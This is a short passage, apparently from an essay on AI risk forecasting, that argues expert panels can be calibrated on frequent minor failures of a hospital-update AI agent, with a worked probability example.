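Smaller questions would test the experts sooner. A panel could predict how many of the hospitals' updates the agent will reverse next year, or whether any one update will disrupt more than ten hospitals. Suppose the panel gives a 10% chance to each of 30 unrelated events. The chance that none happens is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, if 10% is right, but about 74% if the true figure is 1%. A year with none of the 30 would be good evidence that the panel overestimates this kind of failure. It would be weaker evidence about catastrophes, because people who judge common failures well may still be wrong about very rare ones.
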